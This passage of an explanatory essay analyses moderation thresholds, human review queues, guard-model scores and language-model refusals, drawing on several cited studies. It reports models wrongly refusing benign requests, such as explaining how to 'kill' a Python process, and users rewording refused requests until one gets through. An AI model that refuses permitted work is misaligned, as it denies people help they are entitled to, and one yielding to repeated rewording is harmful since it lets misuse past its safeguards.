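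Human review can also add authority. If the publisher has decided to leave up insults against a party's voters, a moderator who applies that policy allows the election comment every time, instead of 70% of the time. Software could apply the same policy, but it couldn't be held accountable for the decision.

### A majority vote has its own threshold

A site could ask several moderators and follow the majority. This makes the outcome more predictable, but it fixes the threshold at 0.5, even if the editors have chosen a different one. The table shows what happens to the election comment when the site draws its reviewers from the same pool of raters.

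| Reviewers | Chance of removal | Expected cost of the decision | Total with reviews at 0.5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1.26 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 22% | 1.33 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 16% | 1.37 | 3.87 |
| All 100 | 0% | 1.50 | 51.50 |

At costs of 5 and 1, the site should block the comment, but a larger panel is less likely to remove it because it identifies the majority's view more reliably. The cost rule uses a threshold of 0.167 rather than a majority. If the site applied that threshold to the panel's objections, one objection from five reviewers would be enough, and the panel would remove the comment 83% of the time. However, small panels also remove too much at a threshold this low.

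Majority voting makes more sense when reviewers apply a rule with a correct answer. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time and they err independently, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) recommend several independent reviews per post for this reason, along with training and clear guidelines. Five reviews at 0.5 each would still cost more than either automatic action on the election comment, so a site should reserve panels for cases where a mistake is far more expensive.

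A panel can also make decisions more consistent. If 40% of moderators object to a comment, two of them chosen at random disagree 48% of the time. Two people who post nearly the same comment could get opposite verdicts almost half the time, just because different moderators reviewed them.

### Predicting which cases need a panel

Reddit's volunteer moderators usually decide alone. Venire is a prototype designed to make their decisions more consistent without sending every case to a panel. It predicts how each member of a forum's team would rule on a comment and recommends a panel if it predicts that they would disagree. The comment then stays in the queue until a set number of moderators have voted, and moderators can't see their colleagues' votes before casting their own.

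Koshy and colleagues tested the idea on two datasets. The first was the toxicity ratings that Gordon and colleagues used for jury learning. For the second, 34 crowdworkers labelled comments under a rule from the forum r/ChangeMyView that bans rudeness and hostility towards other users. Each training comment in the second dataset had one worker's label, as in a typical moderation log, while each of the 200 test comments had ten.

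| | Toxicity ratings | Forum rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training comments | About 80,700 | 3,280 |
| Accuracy in predicting one rater's verdict | 82% | 73% |
| AUROC for finding divisive comments | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Cases needing a panel to nearly match universal panel review | Just over 30% | About 60% |

The AUROC figures are for predictions made without knowing which raters would judge the comment. On the forum rule, the software and the crowdworkers themselves each predicted correctly about 62% of the time whether a comment would divide people. The crowdworkers earned a small bonus for each correct guess.

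The last row comes from simulations in which one randomly chosen rater decided each case unless it went to a panel. On a panel, a second rater also voted, and a third broke the tie if the two disagreed. Koshy and colleagues then checked how often the result matched the majority of everyone who had rated the comment.

The best method sent a case to a panel when the first decision conflicted with the predicted majority view. Choosing cases by predicted disagreement alone didn't seem to improve consistency. Suppose the first moderator removes a comment that only 10% of the team object to. Two random colleagues will both vote to restore it 81% of the time, so a panel usually corrects the mistake. If 45% of the team object, two colleagues will overturn a removal only 30% of the time and a decision to allow the comment 20% of the time. The panel then reverses many decisions but hardly gets closer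 to the majority's view.

A site that considers one kind of error worse than the other would have to adapt this method. By Venire's standard, leaving the election comment up is correct because 70% of raters accept it. At a threshold of 0.167, the site would instead want a second opinion when a moderator allows such a comment.

Before building the system, Koshy and colleagues interviewed eight Reddit moderators. Six thought consistency was desirable, but five worried about the extra work, and three expected panels to slow decisions. One said a verdict after three days hardly matters because by then "the post is gone". Five believed that disagreements on their team were rare. The r/ChangeMyView moderator was less sure, because moderators there rarely learn what their colleagues have decided.

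Six moderators then tried the finished prototype for about 20 minutes each, acting as newcomers to r/ChangeMyView. All six started panels when they were unsure. One hesitated over a comment that called another user a Marxist, wondering whether a political label is an insult. Five found the system helpful for learning an unfamiliar forum's standards. These results are encouraging but limited, because nobody had to deal with the extra votes or delays. Real moderation logs may also be harder to learn from than the crowdworkers' labels, because moderators choose which cases to handle.

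### When reviewers have a queue

All these calculations treat *H* as fixed, but *H* rises when moderators are busy, because other posts have to wait. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Meta's figures for April to June 2023, when Facebook had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts a month per reviewer. If each reviewer worked 160 hours a month and spent one minute on each post, they could check about one post in 400.

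According to Lykouris and Weng, platforms typically send a post to human review when its estimated harmfulness falls between two fixed thresholds. This wastes reviewers' time.

The thresholds apply to a post's average expected harm and ignore how much posts of the same kind vary. If every post of one kind does slightly more harm than good, the average is close to the borderline, but a reviewer would learn nothing that changes the decision to remove them all. Another kind may be harmless on average but include a few very harmful posts, which only a reviewer can pick out.

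Fixed thresholds also don't adjust to the workload. If a news site's moderators can handle 100 comments a day and only 50 fall between the thresholds, half the moderators' time goes unused. If 500 fall between them on election night, 400 have to wait, and most readers may have moved on before a moderator reviews those comments.

Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that compares the benefit of reviewing a post with the length of the queue. Let *r* be the post's decision risk per period. Let *ℓ* be the number of periods during which people will view the post, and *Q* the number of similar posts already waiting. The system admits the post for review if

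*βrℓ* ≥ *Q*.

The constant *β* sets the weight given to preventing losses relative to keeping the queue short. Lykouris and Weng set it to 1/√(*Kℓ*), where *K* is the number of kinds of post and *ℓ* here is the longest viewing time. When a reviewer becomes free, the system picks from the longest queue, after adjusting for how quickly reviewers can handle each kind.

Suppose a site has two kinds of comment, both visible for 100 periods, so *β* is about 0.071. Comments like the election comment have a decision risk of 0.7 per period and join their queue while fewer than five are waiting. Comments with an objection share of 0.05 have a decision risk of 0.25 per period and join only while fewer than two are waiting. Moderators therefore review some fairly safe comments on a quiet day, while the system decides more of the contested ones by itself on a busy night.

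Lykouris and Weng measure each rule by its extra loss compared with an idealised plan that has the same limited staff. In the worst case, the extra loss under fixed thresholds grows in proportion to the time that posts stay visible. Under their rule it grows only with the square root of that time, so quadrupling the time doubles the bound. They prove that no deterministic rule in a broad class can improve on the square root. In a simulation where the number of reviewers regularly dropped from nine to two, their rule's extra loss stayed close to zero. Even a rule that adjusted to known staffing levels did much worse, because it ignored the actual queue.

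The model assumes that a reviewer always discovers a post's true cost, but this assumption fails for the election comment. If a review would only add another vote, there is no benefit to weigh against the queue. The comparison is also somewhat harsh on current practice. An appendix describes a system at Meta that ranks waiting posts by predicted views, severity and review time, so the company already accounts for delay once a post is in the queue.

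### Posts the judge never learns about

Reviewers' decisions also become training data for the judge. Because the judge helps select which posts reviewers see, it can keep its own mistakes from being corrected, a problem called selective sampling.

Lykouris and Weng illustrate this with a platform that receives text posts and videos. Half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful, but the system starts with no data on videos. It follows a common learning strategy that favors reviewing posts when their harm is uncertain. By the time the first videos arrive, many text posts are waiting, and the text queue remains longer than the video queue. Reviewers always take the next post from the longer queue, so they almost certainly never see a video. Without data, the system estimates that videos are neither good nor bad on average and leaves them all up.

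The solution is to have people review some posts so that the judge can learn from them. Lykouris and Weng add a separate queue for posts of a kind the system can't yet classify confidently. The queue holds one post at a time to limit the burden on reviewers, but they review that post before any others. In a simulation of 100,000 periods, this was enough for the system to discover early that the videos were harmful.

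The news site runs the same risk if it reviews only comments with predicted objection shares between 0.1 and 0.5. If the judge gives a new coded insult a score of 0.05, the site publishes every comment that contains it, and no moderator labels one. The site could send a random 1% of its low-scoring comments to moderators as a check. For 9,000 such comments, that is 90 reviews at a total cost of 45. If the scores are accurate, moderators should find four or five violations. If they find 15, the site has good reason to distrust the scores.

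### The price of more reviewers

Tonneau and colleagues estimate what it would cost to staff human review of hate speech adequately. They collected all 375 million public tweets posted on 21 September 2022, before Twitter changed owners, and had native speakers label 540,000 of them in eight languages. Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Violent hateful tweets were no more likely to have disappeared than other hateful tweets.

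Tonneau and colleagues found that no classifier they tested could reliably remove hate speech by itself, because offensive but permitted tweets also received high scores. But the scores were useful for choosing which tweets people should review first, since about half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. The researchers therefore simulated a system in which moderators worked down a list of tweets ranked by predicted hatefulness and early engagement. The simulation used engagement, such as likes and replies, to estimate how many people would see each tweet.

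With the numbers of moderators Twitter reported, this system prevented only 24.5% of exposure to hate speech, on average across six languages. About 1,000 moderators could prevent most exposure in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a similar result. At 20 dollars an hour, preventing 80% of exposure would cost about 1.3% of the company's global revenue for English and 7.9% for all eight languages together. For German, it would cost about 21 million dollars a year.

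Tonneau and colleagues call this financially feasible because it is less than the maximum fines, which are 10% of global turnover under Britain's Online Safety Act and were 50 million euros under the German law then in force. The comparison shows that a platform could afford the moderators, but not that hiring them would save money. A company deciding purely on cost would weigh the expense against the fine it expects to pay, and Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement has lagged.

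An hourly wage also leaves out the distress the work can cause moderators. *HateBuffer* (2025) explores altering hateful text before moderators read it, to protect their mental well-being. If a site includes this distress in *H*, and *H* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the review band shrinks to 0.16–0.2. The election comment then falls outside the band, even if a moderator were certain to decide it correctly.

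### What reviewers see and whether they follow it

A moderator can review a comment without help from the software, or can see the judge's score, the predicted split among raters, or reasons for and against removal. Each of these may help, but a moderator who just copies the judge adds no judgment to justify the cost of the review. If a moderator who would otherwise always be right follows the judge's recommendation a fraction *d* of the time, the cost of reviewing the election comment is 0.7*d* + 0.5, and review stops being worthwhile once *d* exceeds about 0.29. Copying also makes a panel less useful, because five moderators who follow the same score supply only one opinion.

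Venire shows moderators a chart of their colleagues' predicted votes on a comment. Koshy and colleagues argue that moderators should use the chart only to predict what colleagues will think, because the software has no information about the comment that the moderator lacks. Most of the moderators they interviewed seemed to use it this way. Five of the six said the predictions influenced whether they started a panel, and three said the predictions didn't change their own verdict. Two tried to make up their minds before looking at the chart.

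But one moderator said that when they were unsure and the software was confident, "I would probably just go with what the model predicts." The site most needs an independent opinion in uncertain cases. Koshy and colleagues also caution that their evidence consists of moderators' own accounts, and people may not notice that a prediction has influenced them.

In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this influence by asking 50 participants to judge real disputes between consumers and merchants from Dianping, a Chinese review platform. One group decided alone, while the other saw suggestions labelled as coming from AI. Participants who decided alone tended to favour merchants who used certain kinds of power, such as threatening punishment or offering compensation. The suggestions weakened four such biases and removed one, but also strengthened one and introduced another.

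Li and colleagues presented the suggestions as AI advice, but had prepared them from the judgments of real moderators to make sure they were of high quality. The experiment therefore shows that advice presented as coming from AI can change people's decisions, often for the better when the advice is good. It doesn't show how often people would reject bad advice, which a site needs to know if it relies on moderators to catch the automated judge's mistakes.

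Research in other fields is mixed on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. The evidence for it was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work than when paid online workers judged matters in which they had no stake. Professional moderators have expertise, but many also have to make large numbers of decisions quickly, as online workers do. One volunteer told Koshy and colleagues that moderating can feel like "factory work". Experience alone may therefore not protect moderators from automation bias.

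Reasons may help moderators more than a bare recommendation. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) reports an experiment modelled on Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections. Writers received supportive, neutral or argumentative AI feedback on their notes. Among those who engaged with it, argumentative feedback was the most likely to lead to a better note. These writers may have been more willing to revise anyway, and writing a note is a different task from deciding whether to remove a comment. Still, a site could try showing moderators the best argument against their initial decision.

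A site can measure how much its moderators rely on the automated judge by hiding the judge's output on a random sample of cases. If moderators agree with the judge on 70% of those cases but on 90% of the cases where they can see its recommendation, the recommendation is changing their decisions. The site could then have a careful reviewer check cases from both groups to find out whether those changes correct mistakes or add new ones.

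## When the decision is a language model's refusal

Suppose the reader had asked a language model to write the election comment: "Write a comment calling anyone who still votes for them an idiot." Of a hundred raters, 30 think the model should refuse. A guard model could screen the request before it reaches the main model. This stops a bad request early, but the guard has to predict what the answer would contain. A guard that screens the answer can check the actual text, but the user has to wait while the main model writes it.

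The main model may also refuse by itself because its developer trained it to. In that case the deployer has no number to read or change. The model learned what to refuse from examples and rewards, and the deployer can only estimate at what point it refuses by sending many requests and counting the refusals.

When a product combines these layers, their wrongful refusals add up. If a guard on the prompt wrongly blocks 2% of acceptable requests, the model wrongly refuses 3% of the rest, and a guard on the answer wrongly blocks 1% of what remains, the product fails to answer about 6% of acceptable requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports safety tests of the model without the classifiers added in production, so those results don't show how often the whole product refuses.

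### How a token becomes a block

A guard model is often a language model that answers a fixed question with "yes" or "no". Before it produces a word, it gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, used these probabilities to get a score from WildGuard, a guard model that reports whether a prompt is harmful. They took the log probabilities of "yes" and "no", converted them back to ordinary probabilities, and rescaled the two to add up to 1:

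*s* = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

If "yes" has a probability of 0.27, "no" has 0.63 and other tokens have the remaining 0.10, the score *s* is 0.27/0.90 = 0.3. The system blocks the prompt if *s* is at or above its threshold *t*. Software that picks the more likely of the two words has a threshold of 0.5 and lets this prompt through. With a threshold of 1/6, it would block any prompt for which "yes" is at least a fifth as likely as "no".

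A guard's score of 0.3 doesn't mean that 30% of people object, especially if developers trained the guard on majority labels. The guard may also rank borderline texts poorly. Other systems use a number that the model writes in its answer. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) collected verdicts such as "unsafe (0.71)" from language models and used the stated numbers without correcting them. A deployer has to check either kind of score against human ratings before treating it as the share of people who object.

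### How a refusal changes the costs

A wrongful refusal harms the person who asked rather than an author with an audience, so *B* depends on how much that person needed the help and whether they can get it elsewhere. Refusing to write an insult does less harm than refusing to say whether two medicines are safe together, because the person can easily write an insult themselves but may have nobody else to ask about the medicines late at night.

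The harm from wrongly answering, *A*, also falls on different people. The raters who object to the election request won't see the answer unless the user posts it, so *A* is now the harm to third parties, in this case the voters, rather than the burden on an objecting reader. Moderation on the site where the user posts the comment may prevent part of that harm. For a request that could help someone build a weapon, *A* may be thousands of times *B*, and even a tiny chance of misuse justifies a refusal. Raters' opinions are a weak guide to that chance, because most people don't know how useful a technical answer would be to an attacker.

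A user can also reword a refused request. Suppose a fraction *r* of people with harmful requests eventually get the answer this way. Refusing then prevents only 1 − *r* of the harm, and the threshold becomes

*t* = *B*/((1 − *r*)*A* + *B*).

With *A* = 5, *B* = 1 and *r* = 0.6, *t* rises from 0.167 to 0.333, and the model should answer the election request. But honest users can reword their requests too. If 60% of them also succeed, *B* falls in the same proportion and *t* returns to 0.167. Rewording therefore only weakens the case for refusing if people with harmful requests are better at it or more persistent than honest users. For example, if each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past a refusal, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

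| What changes | *A* | *B* | *t* | Election request (*p* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same costs as for a post | 5 | 1 | 0.167 | Refuse |
| The site's own moderation prevents 60% of the harm | 2 | 1 | 0.333 | Answer |
| 60% of harmful requests succeed after rewording | 2 | 1 | 0.333 | Answer |
| 60% of harmful and honest requests succeed after rewording | 2 | 0.4 | 0.167 | Refuse |
| The user has nowhere else to get help | 5 | 3 | 0.375 | Answer |

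Human review is seldom practical because people expect a model to answer within seconds, whereas a post that a moderator approves an hour late will still reach some readers. If the answer is useless by the time a reviewer approves it, honest users lose as much as they would from a refusal, and the company has also paid the reviewer. Review is then worse than refusing at every value of *p*. Review also adds to *H* because a stranger reads a private conversation. The model could instead ask what the user wants the answer for, which takes little effort, but the user can lie.

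### A hundred people rate the same prompts

PluriHarms, a dataset Li and colleagues published in January 2026, measures how much people disagree about requests. They started with 5,692 prompts from an existing safety benchmark and had a language model write 11 versions of each, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. For example, the harmless version of a question about locks is how they work inside, a version in the middle is how to open a basic lock with everyday items, and the most harmful version is how to pick a house lock quickly and quietly without leaving a trace.

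The sample contained 150 of the resulting 62,612 prompts. It covered many kinds of harm and came mostly from the middle of the range. One hundred people in the United States each rated all 150 prompts from 0 to 100, which gave 15,000 ratings. The raters imagined that an assistant had answered each prompt helpfully and accurately, and judged the potential harm. A question about the weather in Seattle marked 0, and a request for help with trafficking children marked 100.

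Ratings broadly followed the intended levels of harm, with a rank correlation of 0.59. People disagreed most about prompts at levels 0.4 to 0.8, somewhat above the middle of the range. One of the most divisive prompts was a question about which objects academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. A student, a nurse or a person in danger could ask it in the same words. Because the researchers deliberately selected borderline prompts, the dataset can't show how often people disagree about ordinary requests.

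The content of a prompt explained 27% of the variation in ratings. Raters gave higher ratings to prompts involving child harm, self-harm or crime, and lower ratings to those involving psychological or social harm. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation, or 6.9% when the statistical model included combinations of traits. People with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, and raters who were male, liberal or more educated tended to give lower ones.

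Li and colleagues argue that the 2.3% still reflects a systematic difference, and that the design limits how large it can be because most of the variation comes from the prompts. That's reasonable, but even a model that included both prompt content and traits explained only about 30% of the variation. As with ratings of offensive posts, a user's age, education and politics would be of little use in predicting how that user would judge a particular request.

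The researchers then tested how well software could predict each person's ratings of 50 prompts. Some methods used the average ratings of the other 100 prompts, while others used that person's own ratings of those prompts. The table gives the average error on the 100-point scale.

| Method | Without the person's own ratings | With the person's own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 38.6 | |
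| WildGuard, yes or no | 40.3 | |
| WildGuard, probability | 36.4 | |
| SafetyAnalyst, a safety model that weighs harms and benefits | 36.1 | 31.1 |
| GPT-4.1, no examples | 26.3 | |
| GPT-4.1, written summary of the raters' values | 26.0 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4.1, 100 rated examples | 25.4 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5, 100 rated examples | 25.6 | 19.5 |

WildGuard's yes-or-no verdicts were slightly worse than random guesses, and its probabilities were only slightly better. The comparison favors GPT-4.1, which received a description of the 100-point scale with examples of both ends, whereas WildGuard's developers built it to separate safe prompts from harmful ones. A correction fitted to some of the ratings might have reduced WildGuard's error considerably, as it did for the models that graded Instagram bullying. Still, a deployer who used the uncorrected score to measure public opinion would be badly wrong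 about borderline requests.

General models predicted ratings better, but Claude Opus 4 refused to rate about 15% of prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 11%. A company using either as a judge would therefore need a rule for missing scores.

Using individual ratings reduced GPT-4.1's error from 25.4 to 19.6 points. No single score can match the ratings of people who disagree. If half the raters give a prompt 20 and the other half give it 80, every score between those numbers has an average error of 30. Personalised predictions can avoid this error, though some of the gain may come from learning that a person rates everything high. A comparison with a model given only each rater's average rating would separate that effect from real differences in values.

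It's also unclear how companies should use personalised predictions. A company could reasonably hide an insulting comment from a reader who dislikes insults. But if someone asks how to open a neighbour's lock, a prediction that they find the question harmless doesn't help the company judge the risk to the neighbour.

### Wrongful refusals and wrongful answers

A model can easily achieve a low rate of harmful answers by refusing nearly everything. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) therefore measures two kinds of mistake in 21 models whose weights anyone can download, including versions of Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. The over-refusal rate is the share of benign prompts that a model refuses, and the harmful compliance rate is the share of toxic prompts to which it gives an unsafe answer.

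The study used four existing sets of test prompts and collected more than 7.1 million responses. Two of the audited models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, also served as judges and labelled each response, including their own, as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The table shows some of the results on OR-Bench, which mainly contains harmless prompts that look dangerous.

| Model | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate |
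|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Suppose 1% of a service's requests are harmful and the models make mistakes at these rates. In 1,000 requests, Llama-3-8B would wrongly refuse about 110 and answer almost none of the ten harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B would wrongly refuse about three and answer about three of the harmful ones. Llama would be the better choice only if a harmful answer were more than about 37 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If half the requests were harmful, Llama would be better as long as a harmful answer were more than about 0.4 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Real traffic contains many easier requests, so these figures illustrate the calculation and are not a forecast of either model's performance.

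Across the 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03, and Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the two failures are effectively independent. But with so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.46 and 0.41. The results for individual models are better evidence. Qwen-2.5-7B made fewer mistakes of both kinds than Llama-3-8B, and Airavata made many of both. Refusing more often can't fix a model's poor ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. At any given level of that ability, though, a model still trades one kind of mistake for the other.

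Many of the wrongful refusals seem to be reactions to single words. Llama-2-7B refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Python process, on the grounds that it couldn't help harm a living being. Better training can reduce such mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B refused 3.67% of the benign OR-Bench prompts, a third of Llama-3-8B's rate, and complied with 0.46% of the harmful ones, only slightly more than Llama-3-8B's 0.30%.

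### Gaps between demographic groups

The audit also compared refusals of prompts about 13 groups, using ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements. If a larger share of the prompts about one group is toxic, a model will refuse more prompts about that group even if it treats every group alike. To correct for this, Al Hasan and Biswas calculated how often the model would refuse prompts about each group if their mix of toxic and benign prompts matched that of the whole collection. They subtracted this adjusted rate from the observed one to get the toxicity-adjusted refusal gap:

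Δ = P(refusal | group) − Σ P(refusal | group, toxicity) P(toxicity).

Suppose a model refuses 80% of the toxic prompts about a group and 10% of the benign ones. If 60% of that group's prompts are toxic, the observed refusal rate is 52%. If half of the whole collection is toxic, the adjusted rate is 45%, seven percentage points lower.

The largest gap in the audit's detailed results is 1.16 percentage points, for Llama-3-8B on prompts about people with physical disabilities. The paper's text gives a gap of 2.16 points for the European model Teuken, but the detailed results show no gap above 0.88 points for it. The gaps are small because about half of ToxiGen is toxic and that share differs little between groups.

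A model can have a small gap and still treat groups unequally. If it refused every benign prompt about one group, the gap for that group would still be zero if the group's prompts had the same mix as the collection. Al Hasan and Biswas label positive gaps as over-protection in one place, but by their formula the gap measures only the effect of the mix. To find unequal treatment, a deployer should compare the adjusted rates or the refusal rates for benign prompts.

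Those benign rates differ by group. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of all benign ToxiGen prompts, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latino people. In one case, Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a person who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. For a user who wants to talk about their own identity, *B* includes the insult of having that identity treated as a danger.

The paper also makes the general claim that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups, which goes well beyond its results. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 8.99% of toxic prompts about mental disability, its highest rate for any group, but no other model had a clear peak on disability. DeepSeek-R1-7B had its lowest rate on mental disability, at 0.05%.

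The harmful compliance rates also depend heavily on the judge. Across models, the two judges' estimates had a correlation of 0.99 for over-refusal but only 0.36 for harmful compliance. One judge estimated Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate at 0.11%, and the other at 1.12%. The judges disagreed mostly about answers that gave partial help or began with a warning.

One author checked 50 responses from XSTest, another of the test sets, on which the judges supposedly disagreed, and reported siding with one judge in 47 cases and the other in 41. Those counts add up to 88, but they could add up to at most 50 if the judges gave different labels, because the author could agree with at most one judge on each response. A separate table also reports perfect agreement on the same test set, so we can't use this check to decide which judge to trust.

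### Limiting the answer instead of refusing the request

Partial answers are hard to label, but they may be the best response when a request has both honest and harmful uses. Suppose the probability of harmful use is *p* = 0.3, the loss from fully answering a harmful request is 5, and the loss from refusing an honest one is 1. A partial answer that gives honest users 60% of the value of a full one and causes 10% of the harm has an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.43, compared with 0.7 for refusing and 1.5 for answering in full. This advantage disappears if the useful and dangerous parts are hard to separate. A partial answer that gave honest users 20% of the value and caused 60% of the harm would have an expected loss of 1.46, which is worse than refusing.

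*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give such answers. OpenAI's earlier models learned to judge the user's intent from the prompt and then either comply or refuse. The result could depend on the wording. For example, o3 gave the specifications of a circuit to ignite a firework composition from a distance when a prompt asked in neutral, technical terms, but refused when another prompt asked for the same information more bluntly.

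Safe-completion training first shows the model examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal with an explanation and suggested alternatives. The model then writes its own responses, and two other models score each one from 0 to 1. One scores safety, *s*, under OpenAI's policy, and the other scores helpfulness, *h*, which includes useful alternatives as well as direct answers. The reward is *h* × *s*. The scores below are invented.

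| Response | *h* | *s* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Overview with some restricted detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

A clearly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little. The last response breaks the policy slightly but still gets more than the fully compliant overview. Yuan and colleagues describe the policy as a strict constraint, but multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores allows some safety to be traded for helpfulness. The amount depends on how harshly the safety model scores borderline violations, so the people who design its scoring also set a threshold.

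### What the new training achieved

Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT to compare two otherwise matched models, one trained to refuse and one trained on safe completions. The model trained on safe completions was safer on requests with unclear intent and about as safe on the others, although it did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity. Its safe answers to malicious requests scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of that difference comes from the scale, which gives the lowest mark to a bare refusal and a higher one to a refusal with safety advice or useful alternatives.

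Human reviewers compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Comparison | Answers rated safe | More helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Matched model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining comparisons of helpfulness were ties. GPT-5 Thinking differs from o3 in many other ways, so comparing the matched models gives a cleaner estimate. Mistakes also became less serious. On prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The experiment had only three to five reviewers per comparison, which is too few to measure how much the public would disagree about a particular answer.

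By September 2026, OpenAI's main measure in this part of its safety testing was the rate of safe completions, meaning responses that don't break the policy. A needless refusal would presumably count as safe, so the company also tests how often models refuse legitimate requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on both measures. The safety tests were built around cases that earlier models had handled badly, which probably favours a newer model. OpenAI also warns that the error rates don't represent normal use.

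The tests can also be wrong about what counts as a violation. OpenAI traced one of GPT-5.5's evaluation scores to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, but translating such text didn't break the company's policy.

### Where the detail has to stop

Safe completions still need a rule about which details to withhold. OpenAI's test is whether an answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". For instance, the model may give a broad overview of well-known methods that car thieves use, but not targeted instructions. Many answers fall between these two. They might name a tool, explain why some locks are weaker, or list the car models that have them. Each added detail helps both worried owners and thieves, and people will disagree about where to stop. A user can also start with a general question and ask for a little more detail each time.

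The user's apparent intent still matters. If someone says they want to blow up a building, then under the policy, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to others. GPT-6 Astra also applies stricter limits to users who are, or seem to be, under 18, and can refuse more dual-use requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as a possible high risk. These limits are imposed by OpenAI, unlike settings that users choose for themselves.

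For the election request, the model could offer to criticise the party instead of insulting its voters. Suppose 5% of raters object to a comment that attacks the party's record, 15% to one that calls its voters badly informed, and 30% to one that calls them idiots. At a threshold of 0.167, the model may write either of the first two, and at 0.5 it may write any of the three.

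## Letting each user set the threshold

The news site could let each reader choose their own threshold instead of setting one for everybody. The judge still gives the election comment a predicted objection share of 0.3, but the software hides the comment only from readers whose threshold is 0.3 or lower.

Readers can set a threshold with a slider, as they could for Perspective's score in Jigsaw's experimental tool Tune. Category switches use separate scores for insults, profanity or threats, each with its own cut-off. The software can also learn the threshold from feedback. It asks whether the reader would want to see a comment scored at 0.5, then one at 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range. If the reader objected to every comment above a certain score and to none below it, four answers would narrow the threshold to a range of about 0.06.

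A shared score ranks all comments in the same order for everyone, but readers' actual objections don't follow that order closely. Suppose the judge gives the election comment 0.3 and a joke full of swearing 0.5. A reader who dislikes political insults but enjoys swearing wants to hide only the election comment, but any threshold that hides it also hides the joke. Separate categories fix this case, but they don't help a reader who minds insults to voters but not to politicians.

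Predicting each reader's own judgment changes the score as well as the cut-off. For this reader, a personal model might score the election comment 0.8 and the joke 0.1, so any threshold between those scores would separate the two. Individual ratings made predictions more accurate in both jury learning and PluriHarms. But the model needs a history of the reader's ratings, and the reader can't inspect what it has learned as easily as a slider's position.

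### How much a personal threshold helps

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, the survey that supplied the ratings for jury learning, reports an early measurement of individual users' thresholds. Each participant rated 20 comments and said whether they would want to see them. For each person, the researchers tried every threshold on Perspective's score and kept the lowest one with the best F1. F1 combines precision (the share of hidden comments that the person wanted hidden) with recall (the share of unwanted comments that the threshold hid). People who wanted to see everything got a threshold of 1.

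| Threshold | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One for everybody | 0.37 |
| Tuned to race | 0.36 |
| Tuned to gender | 0.40 |
| Tuned to the importance of religion | 0.41 |
| Tuned to age | 0.44 |
| One for each person (average) | 0.68 |

The median personal threshold was 0.61, and personal thresholds gave 71.5% of participants more accurate decisions than the common threshold did. Kumar and colleagues describe the average gain as 86%. Demographic groups produced only small gains, which fits the later evidence that traits explain little of how people rate a comment.

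The 86% looks less impressive because the common threshold was a weak baseline. Its precision was 0.35, so people wanted to see about two-thirds of what it hid. Together with its accuracy of 0.37, this implies that people wanted to hide roughly 35% of the comments and that the threshold hid nearly all of them. A site that hid nothing would have been right about 65% of the time, almost as often as the personal thresholds.

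The common threshold did so badly because F1 doesn't count comments correctly left up. Suppose a person wants to hide seven of 20 comments. Hiding all 20 gives a higher F1 than hiding none (0.52 versus 0), even though its accuracy is lower (0.35 versus 0.65).

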